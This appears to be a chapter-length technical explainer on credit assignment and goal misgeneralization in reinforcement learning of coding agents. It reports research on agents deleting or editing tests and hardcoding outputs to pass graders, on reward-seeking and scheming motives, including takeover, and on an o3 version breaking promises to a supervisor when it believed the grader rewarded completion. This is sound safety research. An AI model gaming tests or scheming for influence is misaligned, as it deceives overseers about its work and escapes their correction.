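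*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the mask by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer questions using a search engine, once with the mask and once without. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model gave exactly the right answer 43.1% of the time with the mask and 34.3% without it, and the masked version did better on all seven sets. This shows that the mask helps an agent learn the task, though the experiment covered only one model and one algorithm. Because it measured only correct answers, it doesn't show what either version was trying to achieve.

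Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed the mask, but in an earlier training stage where no reward multiplies the observation terms.

### One credit for a whole episode

The simplest choice for the credit $A_i$ is the reward itself, but training is steadier if it compares each attempt with a typical one. Subtracting a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on the action, leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1:

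$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The agent makes $G$ attempts, and attempt $i$ receives

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

If one of four attempts at the leap-year bug passes, that attempt gets $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and each failure gets $-0.25$. If all four pass or all four fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing. Verma therefore recommends checking, before a long training run, that the model succeeds at the tasks sometimes but not always.

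In its usual form, GRPO gives this number to every token the agent wrote in the attempt. The useless edit to schedule.py and the edit to dates.py that fixed the fault both get 0.75. If an attempt found the faulty function but made a typing error in the repair, every step gets −0.25, including the ones that found the function. Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can reinforce mistakes in successful episodes and penalize useful progress in failed ones. The episode contains observations that would distinguish a slip from nonsense, but GRPO doesn't use them to assign credit. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, point out that an error message can show why an attempt failed, while a reward of zero can't.

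Uniform credit can still work because the errors tend to average out. Over many attempts, opening dates.py appears more often in the successes than in the failures, while pointless edits appear about equally in both, so the useful step becomes more likely. But the credit is noisy, because in any one episode the credit for an action also reflects everything the agent did before and after it. Zhang's survey estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for a single action is roughly a hundred times worse in a 100-turn episode than in a single answer. It also cites work in which agents under episode-level credit settled into repetitive behaviour, apparently because training didn't distinguish productive actions from redundant ones.

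### How an observation moves credit

A critic offers a way to use the observations. It is a second learned function, $V(h)$, that estimates the reward still to come after history $h$. Developers train it on finished episodes, by comparing its estimates with the rewards that followed. The credit for a step is then the change in the estimate, plus any reward the step received:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

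The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Setting it to 1 removes the discount, as *EPO* (2025) does when training agents that receive a reward only on the last turn. Estimated future reward is zero once the episode ends, so the final step is credited with the final reward minus the last estimate before the end.

The observation enters through $h_{t+1}$. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by treating the agent's whole reply as a single action and taking the critic's next estimate at the last token of the environment's response.

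Suppose an agent is repairing a program with ten tests, and the critic's estimate is 0.3. The agent makes an edit, reruns the tests and sees nine pass, and the estimate rises to 0.8. The agent then fixes the remaining fault and submits, and the final reward is 1. If the edit and the test run count as one step, that step earns a credit of $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and the last step earns $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The credits add up to 0.7, which is the reward minus the first estimate.

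The sum doesn't depend on what the agent saw in between. If the critic had responded to the test report with 0.1, the edit would have earned −0.2 and the last step 0.9, for the same total:

| Estimate after the test report | Final reward | Credit for the edit | Credit for the last step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

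In general, each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so with no discounting

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\delta_t = R(\tau) - V(h_0)$$

The test report changed how credit was divided between the steps, but not the total. In the bottom row, the edit keeps its 0.5 even though the episode failed, whereas GRPO would have given both steps the same negative number.

A step can also get credit just for revealing good news. When an agent opens a file and finds the bug half repaired, the critic's estimate of success jumps, and opening the file gets the credit. If the critic is accurate, this evens out, because the same step reveals bad news on other occasions. But the critic only predicts success, and its predictions don't always measure what an action caused. Zhang gives an extreme example in abstract form. In one concrete version, an agent restarts a server in exactly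 those episodes where a hidden setting is on, which is half of them, and every episode succeeds. The restart may have been essential when the setting was on and would have been harmless otherwise, in which case it helps on average. Or it may have been unnecessary when the setting was on and would have caused failure when it was off, in which case it hurts on average. The records are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from the text alone whether the restart deserves positive or negative credit.

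Jung and colleagues measure the change in the chance of success instead of relying on a critic's estimate. A language model compares successful and failed attempts at a task and picks out a stretch of a successful attempt that may have been decisive. The training program then restores the environment to its state just before that stretch, lets the current agent continue several times, and does the same from the state just after it. The difference in success rates is the stretch's estimated credit, which the method adds to the GRPO credit when it is positive. Averaged over three sets of tasks, the results were 9.9% better than GRPO's in relative terms for a model with 2 billion weights and 7.1% better for one with 4 billion. Because the method ignores negative differences, it increases the total credit rather than only redistributing it.

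The evidence for learned critics, which are usually used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is mixed. Li, Zhou and their co-authors found that GRPO training often collapsed abruptly on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, while PPO was steadier. Jin and colleagues also saw steadier training with PPO, but faster early progress with GRPO. PPO's final score was clearly higher for one of their four models (43.1% against 35.0%), and GRPO's was slightly higher for the other three. These experiments all measured task success, so they can't show whether a critic changes an agent's goal.

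### Potential-based shaping

The cancelling estimates are an instance of an older result on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Shaping can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a program meant to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. It earned a bonus for moving towards the destination and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Similarly, a coding agent that earned 0.1 whenever a test went from failing to passing could break and fix one test repeatedly until the episode ended.

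Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, and pay the agent for the change in that number:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding the potential-based reward $F$ leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. The converse also holds: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment. For the coding agent, the potential could be 0.1 times the number of passing tests. Breaking a test would then lose the agent 0.1 and fixing it would return the 0.1, so the agent would gain nothing by repeatedly breaking and fixing tests. A bonus that the agent can collect only once also prevents this repetition, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that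 it can still change which episodes score best.

The proof for a finite episode without discounting is the same cancellation as in the worked example. All the added rewards together come to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential at the end is always zero, only the starting potential remains, and the agent can't influence that. *HarnessMDP* (2026) expresses this as

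$$J_\Phi(\pi) = J(\pi) - C$$

where $J_\Phi$ is the average reward with shaping and $C$ is the average starting potential, which is the same for every policy. A constant can't change which policy scores higher.

A critic can serve as the potential. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) showed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that when $\Phi = V$, the shaped reward for a step equals the credit $\delta_t$. So the 0.5 and 0.2 in the worked example are shaped rewards, with the critic's estimates as the potential. The critic changes during training, but *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, as long as the potential is zero at the end of every episode.

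This result limits what observations can do through the critic. Subtracting the same constant from two equal scores leaves them equal, so the two agents behind the leap-year patch still score the same as long as they act alike in training. The shaped reward can't rank one goal above the other unless the original reward already does, no matter how many test reports the critic uses.

### When a predictor of reward earns credit

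Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the set of best policies, but real training may stop before it finds one of them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping therefore changes the path of learning. A learner with unlimited experience can correct a bad starting point, but a developer who stops after a few hundred updates gets whatever the agent has learned by then. If the set of best policies contains both an agent that wants correct programs and an agent that wants passing tests, the path may also determine which of them training reaches.

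Training also tends to use the critic in a way that the guarantee doesn't fully cover. The cancellation works if each action receives credit for all the shaped rewards that come after it. Schulman and colleagues' method, generalized advantage estimation, gives later ones less weight. With no discounting, the credit for step $t$ is

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

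where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. In the worked example, the edit earns $0.5 + 0.2\lambda$, which is 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.7 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the average update is correct even if the critic is bad, but the credit is noisy because it includes everything that happened afterwards. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the noise, and it introduces a systematic error if the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues call that kind of error "more pernicious" than noise, because an algorithm with systematic errors can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

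This could favour the wrong action. Suppose that most episodes in which all the visible tests passed have ended in success, so the critic gives a high estimate after a clean test report. An agent then deletes the one test it can't satisfy. The next report shows no failures, and the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.95. The agent submits, the grader runs its own copy of the tests, and the reward is 0. At $\lambda = 0$, deleting the test is credited with $+0.65$ and submitting with $-0.95$. The sum is $-0.3$, as it should be, but training has made deletion more probable and submission less probable.

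A larger $\lambda$ helps if the bad result comes soon. At $\lambda = 0.95$, deletion earns $0.65 - 0.95 \times 0.95 = -0.25$, so training discourages it. But if the agent does other work for twenty turns before the grader runs, and the estimate stays at 0.95, the penalty for the deletion is multiplied by $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. Deletion then earns $0.65 - 0.34 = +0.31$. So the correction gets weaker as episodes get longer, at least if developers apply $\lambda$ per turn and keep it fixed.

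More training should correct this, provided the agent deletes tests often enough for the critic to learn that a clean report means little after a deletion. The critic also has to detect the deletion in a history that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and Zhang notes that accurate value estimates are notoriously hard to learn even over thousands of tokens. And because the agent changes during training, the critic keeps receiving histories unlike the ones it learned from. Until the critic catches up, the agent gets credit for producing an observation that used to predict reward. This may teach the agent only a habit of deleting tests. If the agent also looked for other ways to get clean reports when it couldn't delete tests, it would have a proxy goal.

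Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a critic that had made this kind of mistake. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic had learned to assign a high value to the end of the level, which had only predicted the reward, and not to the coin.

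Unlike the experiments with search engines and shopping sites, this one tested which outcome the agents favoured once the reward and its predictor no longer coincided. Its agents were small networks that played from screen pixels, so the result may not carry over to language models. The policy had also learned to move right, which differed from what the critic had learned, so the experiment doesn't show that the critic's mistake caused the policy's. Testing that would require training agents with the same rewards but different critics, then moving the coin.

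## Which goals reward can tell apart, and what observations add

An agent that runs for the coin and an agent that runs for the right-hand wall collect the same reward as long as every coin lies beside the wall. This is an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Observations can help by leading the agents into situations where they choose differently and so can earn different rewards.

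### One patch, three explanations

Suppose a company asks for a date function that follows the real calendar, but one of the visible tests requires a payment on 29 February 2100 because its writer thought every fourth year was a leap year. The agent reads the test, makes the function return 29 days for that month, and gets a reward of 1. It would get the same reward whether it wanted only to pass the tests, wanted a correct program and shared the test writer's mistake, or wanted what the client wants and took the test as a better guide to that than the request, perhaps because the client's contracts really do count leap years that way.

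A lost reward is just as ambiguous. An agent that adds the century rule and fails the test could stop caring whether the program is correct, or it could come to believe that clients want what their tests require, even where their instructions differ. If a later client warned that the tests were out of date, an agent with the new belief would follow the calendar again, while one with the new goal would keep passing the tests.

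Langosco and colleagues compare the problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an agent act and tries to infer what reward the agent is pursuing. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes none of the agent's choices. The rest arises because the program has seen only situations in which the same actions are best under two different rewards. New situations can resolve this second kind of ambiguity if somebody can supply and score them.

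Agents with different goals can earn the same reward throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The developers have records of temperature, rainfall and wind but none of sunshine, so their reward can't depend on whether an answer about sunshine is true. One possible agent reports its own best guess about everything, while another gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. If the evaluators are right throughout training, both agents get the same reward. The paper proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect. Training might still produce an honest agent most of the time, but the theorem doesn't give the odds.

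### Motives that train equally well

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses a framework called the behavioral selection model to work out which motives could survive training. A motive is whatever in the network pushes the agent towards actions that it expects to lead to a particular outcome. Training strengthens or weakens a motive depending on whether those actions lead to reward. If a motive for getting rid of awkward tests leads the agent to delete them, and the deletions lead to reward, the motive gains influence over the agent. If the grader restores the tests and the episode fails, the motive loses influence.

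Three families of motives do as well as possible by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something close to it, such as being the version the company deploys. *Schemers* earn reward as a means to influence after training, which would help them get what they want, like the robot that went to corner A so that it could later go to corner B. *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower motives, such as wanting tests to pass and wanting users to sound pleased, that together happen to earn full reward. Any of these could have produced the leap-year patch. The motive the developers intended does equally well only if the grader makes no mistakes.

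Long episodes with a single final reward also do not distinguish between two kinds of fitness-seekers. One wants reward for the whole episode, and the other cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. Without discounting, the same final reward reinforces every action, so the two agents behave identically. The difference could matter later. Redwood Research suggests that an agent concerned only with its current action might be less likely to attempt a takeover, because a takeover would be nearly impossible to accomplish in one action.

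Reward can't distinguish between the families of goals, so something else must determine which one an agent learns. Redwood Research points out that a schemer needs extra reasoning, roughly "seek reward only because it serves my long-term goal", and that this reasoning might fade if training never requires it, leaving a fitness-seeker. Others expect schemers because so many different long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme. Critics reply that networks don't acquire goals at random, so the number of possible goals is weak evidence without an account of which ones networks learn easily. A language model also starts from human writing, and during training it may never try some of the cheats that reward would have strengthened.

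A more basic objection is that the model leaves out reflection. A capable agent might think over its motives and revise them, or pick up ideas from other copies through a shared memory. Much of what people want comes from culture, and selection among their ancestors explains only part of it. If AI agents develop in a similar way, an argument an agent reads might change its goals without any grader scoring the result. Proponents of the model accept that this could turn out to be the main influence on AI motives, but it is speculative for now.

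Even with access to a real model, developers may not be able to identify the family. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a version of OpenAI's model o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, before safety training. In a simple task, it often followed a hint about what would score well over a direct instruction. Some people concluded that it only wanted reward on the current episode. The paper instead concludes that "we can't tell what it is", partly because the model reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think that its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

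### Ten thousand episodes

Two versions of the coding agent go through 10,000 training episodes. They are equally able and never fail by accident, but one aims to write correct programs and the other aims to make the visible tests pass. In the 9,900 episodes where the tests are correct, both versions always get a reward of 1, no matter how much they read.

In the other 100 episodes, a visible test wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, the instruction asks for the real calendar, and the agent reads both. The version whose goal is a correct program adds the century rule, fails the test and earns 0. The version whose goal is passing tests returns 29 days for February 2100 and earns 1. Their average rewards are 0.99 and 1.00, so the reward favours the wrong goal. This difference depends on the first version noticing that the test and the instruction conflict. If it hadn't, it would have followed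 the test too and earned the same reward.

The gap is only 0.01, but it is the only difference that training can act on. GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Every attempt in the 9,900 episodes succeeds and gets a credit of zero, so those episodes contribute nothing. With four attempts per task, the other 100 episodes come from 25 tasks. Suppose a model usually follows the calendar but follows the wrong test in one attempt out of a hundred. When one attempt in a group of four follows the wrong test, it gets a credit of 0.75 and the three correct ones get −0.25 each. But the chance that none of the 100 attempts follows the wrong test is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. All the attempts at those 25 tasks then fail, and the model learns nothing from them.

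The example can be put more generally. Let $c$ be the share of episodes in which the tests conflict with the instruction, $s$ the share of those conflicts that the agent notices, and $q$ the share of noticed conflicts in which the grader rewards the correct program instead of the one that fits the visible test. Then

$$J_{\text{correct}} - J_{\text{tests}} = c\,s\,(2q - 1)$$

Here $c = 0.01$, $s = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the reward difference is −0.01. Better observations can raise $s$, which increases the size of the difference, but its sign depends only on $q$. If the grader is usually wrong about the conflicts, an agent that wants correct programs loses more reward when it reads more carefully.

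A hidden test can reverse the result. Suppose that in the same 100 episodes the grader ignores the visible tests and runs a hidden one, which expects February 2100 to have 28 days. The correct program now earns 1 and the other earns 0, so $q = 1$ and the averages change places. But a third agent, one that wants whatever the grader rewards and guesses it accurately, does equally well under both graders:

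| What the agent wants | Average reward, wrong visible test | Average reward, correct hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| A correct program | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Visible tests that pass | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Whatever the grader rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this third kind of agent by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They used documents because a model that reads such a claim in its prompt may disbelieve it or recognize a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A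 version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This experiment comes closer to measuring a goal than comparing success rates does, because the experimenters set the model's belief and watched how the model acted on it. It doesn't establish why the model followed the grader, since a schemer would too. Both sets of documents also made the earlier version break fewer promises than it had before reading any, perhaps by drawing its attention to honesty. The two versions had received different amounts of reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how their observations contributed. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding training cases in which goals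 diverge may not remove a reward-seeker, because an agent that correctly anticipates the grader scores well on those cases too.

Real training tasks contain graders that are too lax and graders that are wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from the training data of a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the proper fix on a case the task described. A test that accepts both patches doesn't favor an agent that wants a correct program, so such tasks resemble the 9,900 episodes. Language models can write more tests to repair these tasks, but 61.9% of the repair tests they wrote rejected the proper fix. A developer who added these tests without checking them would create more episodes like the other 100.

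*SpecGuard* (2026) cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. Agents commonly changed the tests or wrote the expected outputs into the program instead of reporting that the tests conflicted with the task. This behavior alone doesn't establish what the agents wanted. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that a solution that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones isn't necessarily cheating, and looks for further signs, such as values copied from the tests. According to *Building to the Test* (2026), a passing score also doesn't show that a coding agent built what the user asked for if the agent can run its checker while it works.

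### A coin in plain sight

The CoinRun experiment demonstrated the same problem early on, with a reward that contained no mistakes. The researchers generated the levels automatically, so agents had to learn to cross unfamiliar ground and avoid enemies, and they could see the coin in the images they played from. They still learned to run to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the coin as its example, distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers supply is itself a flawed proxy for what they want. The 100 wrong tests are a case of misspecification, but the agent could also learn the wrong goal from the other 9,900 episodes, where the reward is right.

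In CoinRun, agents did much better at finding moved coins when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to train agents that found coins anywhere. The coin was visible under all of these conditions, but moving it during training meant that an agent could miss it by running to the right, and so lose reward.

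Measuring the improvement takes care, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it on the way past. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with moved coins, and that a baseline got it in 55.50%. The difference might only reflect that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper describes a second agent, trained with a method built to extend concepts to new cases. It kept learning in the levels with moved coins, without receiving reward information there, and learned to go for the coin. So observations without rewards can help settle an agent's goal, at least when the training method is designed to use them that way.

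In another of their games, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and how it learned. In a different game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, though it needed only half of them. The researchers suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it collected them more often than it opened chests. In long coding episodes, an agent could come to value a clean test report in a similar way.

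### Features, earlier goals and unrewarded objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these leanings by training 298 small agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in an 8-by-8 maze. The agents saw the maze as an image, earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that no agent had been rewarded for finding.

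They first checked whether the agents had consistent preferences. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to score every object, then used the scores to predict its choices in the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, the predictions identified the preferred object 89.73% of the time. Because the agents never had to choose between the objects in these pairs during training, this is evidence about their goals.

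The agents' preferences depended on how their goals looked. An agent trained to find a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained to find a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. The mazes and rewards followed the same rules in both cases. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and black mattered least, possibly because the maze walls were also black. The form of an observation can therefore influence which goal an agent learns, at least when several of its features predict the reward equally well.

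Earlier goals also persisted. An agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less from the second. If an agent had first learned to find a red diamond, training on a red cross mainly strengthened its preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. An agent that already heads for red objects will find red crosses without learning anything about their shape.

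Brown and Young then tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their model assigns a value to each feature and simulates how reward would change those values at each stage of training. With 57 fitted parameters shared by all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time. A version that used only the last training goal was right 77.28% of the time. A version that used all the goals but ignored their order reached 87.10%, almost as high as the full model, so order seems to matter less overall than it did in particular cases.

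For some agents, the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing. The model's equations show how such an object could still affect the goal. Let $p_g$ and $p_d$ be the probabilities that the agent goes to the rewarded object and to the distractor. If all features were equally easy to learn, the change in the feature values would be proportional to

$$(1 - p_g)\,\phi_g - p_d\,\phi_d$$

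where $\phi_g$ and $\phi_d$ list the features of the two objects. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring, $p_g = 0.6$ and $p_d = 0.3$. The value of crosses rises by 0.4 units and the value of rings falls by 0.3. Red belongs to both objects, so its value rises by only $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$. Without the ring, red would have gained as much as the cross shape. Seeing an unrewarded red object, and sometimes wasting steps on it, steers the agent away from valuing red things in general.

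The evidence for this effect is indirect, because Brown and Young left the agents trained with distractors out of their direct analysis of preferences. But a model they fitted only to agents trained without distractors predicted the others about as well as a model fitted to every agent. They used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one run per agent, so the particular leanings may not carry over to language models. If earlier goals also persist in language models, what a language model learned before reinforcement learning could affect which goal it learns from an ambiguous reward.

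### Training on the episodes that separate goals

Developers can't anticipate every feature an agent might learn to pursue, but they may be able to search for episodes that would reveal a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) divides training situations, or levels, into distinguishing and non-distinguishing ones. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal also earns the most true reward possible. In a distinguishing level, at least one such policy earns less.

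Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. With correct hidden tests in the 100 episodes, the agent that wants the visible tests to pass averages 0.99, and the best possible average is 1.00. Real training stops short of the best average, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of it, it may produce this agent. The paper proves more generally that when the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy that pursues the proxy goal can count as good enough.

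The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret in a level $\theta$, meaning how far it falls short of the best that any policy could do there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the average reward in that level. An adversary picks the mixture of levels in which the policy's regret is highest, and training minimizes that highest regret. The adversary would choose the 100 episodes, where the passing-tests agent's regret is 1, even though its average regret over all 10,000 episodes was only 0.01. Using regret instead of low reward also keeps the adversary from filling training with impossible tasks, since no policy can do better than zero on those. The paper proves that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this measure is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any mixture of the same levels, including one almost entirely of distinguishing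 levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with simulated mice in mazes. In one game the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it usually lay on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every game. The regret-based methods stored the levels where the current agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible score, and trained on those more often. In the corner game, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. When the most advanced method was given the exact best possible score for each level, it produced agents with the right goal in all three games, even with one distinguishing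 level in 100,000.

Developers usually don't know the best possible score in a level. They can estimate it with the best score reached there so far, but this worked badly with keys and chests. High scores in the distinguishing levels were so rare that the method underestimated how much the agent was missing, and the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. Long coding tasks could have the same problem when few attempts succeed. A method that only replays levels can't use a distinguishing level that never turns up, but one that edits levels can sometimes create such levels.

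The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct in the distinguishing levels. If the grader runs the wrong visible test in the 100 episodes, the agent that wants a correct program has a regret of 1 there, and the adversary would repeatedly give it those episodes, training it to follow the wrong test. Developers would therefore have to check the graders before searching for such episodes. For coding tasks, *SpecGuard* proposes having a language model write a formal specification from the task description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. If no program could satisfy both the specification and the tests, the proof-checking language Lean produces a proof of the conflict before any agent attempts the task. Discarding the task would remove the reward for following a wrong test, but the remaining episodes would give both goals the same score. Correcting the test and keeping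 the task would give the agent that wants a correct program the higher reward.

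## Training the agent to predict its observations

Corrected tests and better-chosen episodes act on an agent through its reward. Developers can also keep the tasks and reward the same and change the loss mask, so that the model has to predict the test reports and error messages it would otherwise only read. Wrong expectations about the environment then add to the loss directly, which is the kind of pressure Yudkowsky had in mind. The same network predicts observations and chooses actions, so these updates could also affect what the agent does. Prediction training is therefore an obvious way to test whether observations can change an agent's goals without a grader.

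### A second loss on the same episode

In ordinary imitation training, a model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded episodes, and the mask hides whatever the environment returned. Zhang and colleagues removed the mask from the observations, in a method they call ActObs. The usual loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to it. If these losses add up to $S_{\text{act}}$ over the $N_{\text{act}}$ action tokens of an episode, and to $S_{\text{obs}}$ over its $N_{\text{obs}}$ observation tokens, the combined loss is

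$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \frac{S_{\text{act}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{obs}}}{N_{\text{act}} + \lambda\,N_{\text{obs}}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much an observation token counts. At $\lambda=0$ the training is ordinary imitation, and at $\lambda=1$ both kinds of token count equally. The denominator keeps the scale of the loss from changing with $\lambda$.

At one point in the leap-year episode, the agent edits schedule.py and the test fails again. Ordinary imitation makes the model more likely to produce that edit. ActObs also makes it more likely to predict the failure that follows. This adds almost no computation, because the network already computes a probability for every token in the episode. But a deployed agent never has to write its own test reports, so predicting them is useful only if it improves the agent's choice of actions.

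In reinforcement learning, developers can add a similar term to the GRPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}$$

The reward doesn't multiply the second term, so a failed episode can teach the model as much about the terminal as a successful one. If the loss mask is forgotten, by contrast, the negative credit of a failed episode trains the model to assign lower probability to what really happened.

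### Prediction before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues used the 50,000 recorded terminal episodes to train two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained one version of each on the actions alone and another on both actions and observations, with $\lambda=1$. They then trained every version for the same 135 steps of GRPO, with a pass-or-fail reward and no prediction loss. Finally, they tested each version on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that appeared in neither stage of training, with 16 attempts at each task.

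| Model and imitation targets | Solved in one attempt, before GRPO | Solved in one attempt, after GRPO | Solved at least once in 16 attempts, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, actions only | 4.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| 4B, actions and observations | 4.4% | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| 8B, actions only | 9.2% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| 8B, actions and observations | 7.9% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

Observation training didn't help before reinforcement learning, and at 8B it slightly hurt. After GRPO, the 4B model did better in a single attempt with observation training, while the 8B model did worse in a single attempt but solved more tasks within sixteen. The last column is coarse because it rests on small differences, 24 tasks against 21 at 8B and 17 against 16 at 4B. The published margins of error cover random variation between attempts but not between training runs, so repeating the whole experiment might give different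 results. The clearest gain was on 225 code-editing tasks of a type absent from the training, where the 4B model's single-attempt score after GRPO was 13.9% with observation training and 9.7% without it. At 8B the scores were 14.2% and 12.7%.

The timing of the observation training mattered. When the team trained models on observations for one pass through the data and on actions for a second, GRPO produced no such gain at 16 attempts. A model trained on observations alone solved no tasks. The team also paired actions with observations from other episodes, which cut the 8B model's single-attempt score before GRPO from 7.9% to 3.7%, so learning false consequences harmed its choice of actions. Unrelated system logs left the score at 7.9%, as did true observations. Those comparisons come from before GRPO, when true observations hadn't yet brought any benefit, so they don't show whether the later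 gains depended on the observations being true.

To explain the gains, the team measured the entropy of the models' probabilities over possible actions. After GRPO, the models that had learned to predict observations kept more entropy. Their entropy was about the same as the other models' at the start of a command, but higher in later parts, such as file paths and settings. The agent that tried thirteen ways of starting a virtual machine was one of these models. The 8B model's action probabilities also stayed closer to their starting values during GRPO. Randomness alone doesn't explain the result, since the gap at 16 attempts remained when the team raised the action-only model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched. In the 8B experiments, raising $\lambda$ further increased the number of tasks solved within eight attempts and further reduced the number solved in one.

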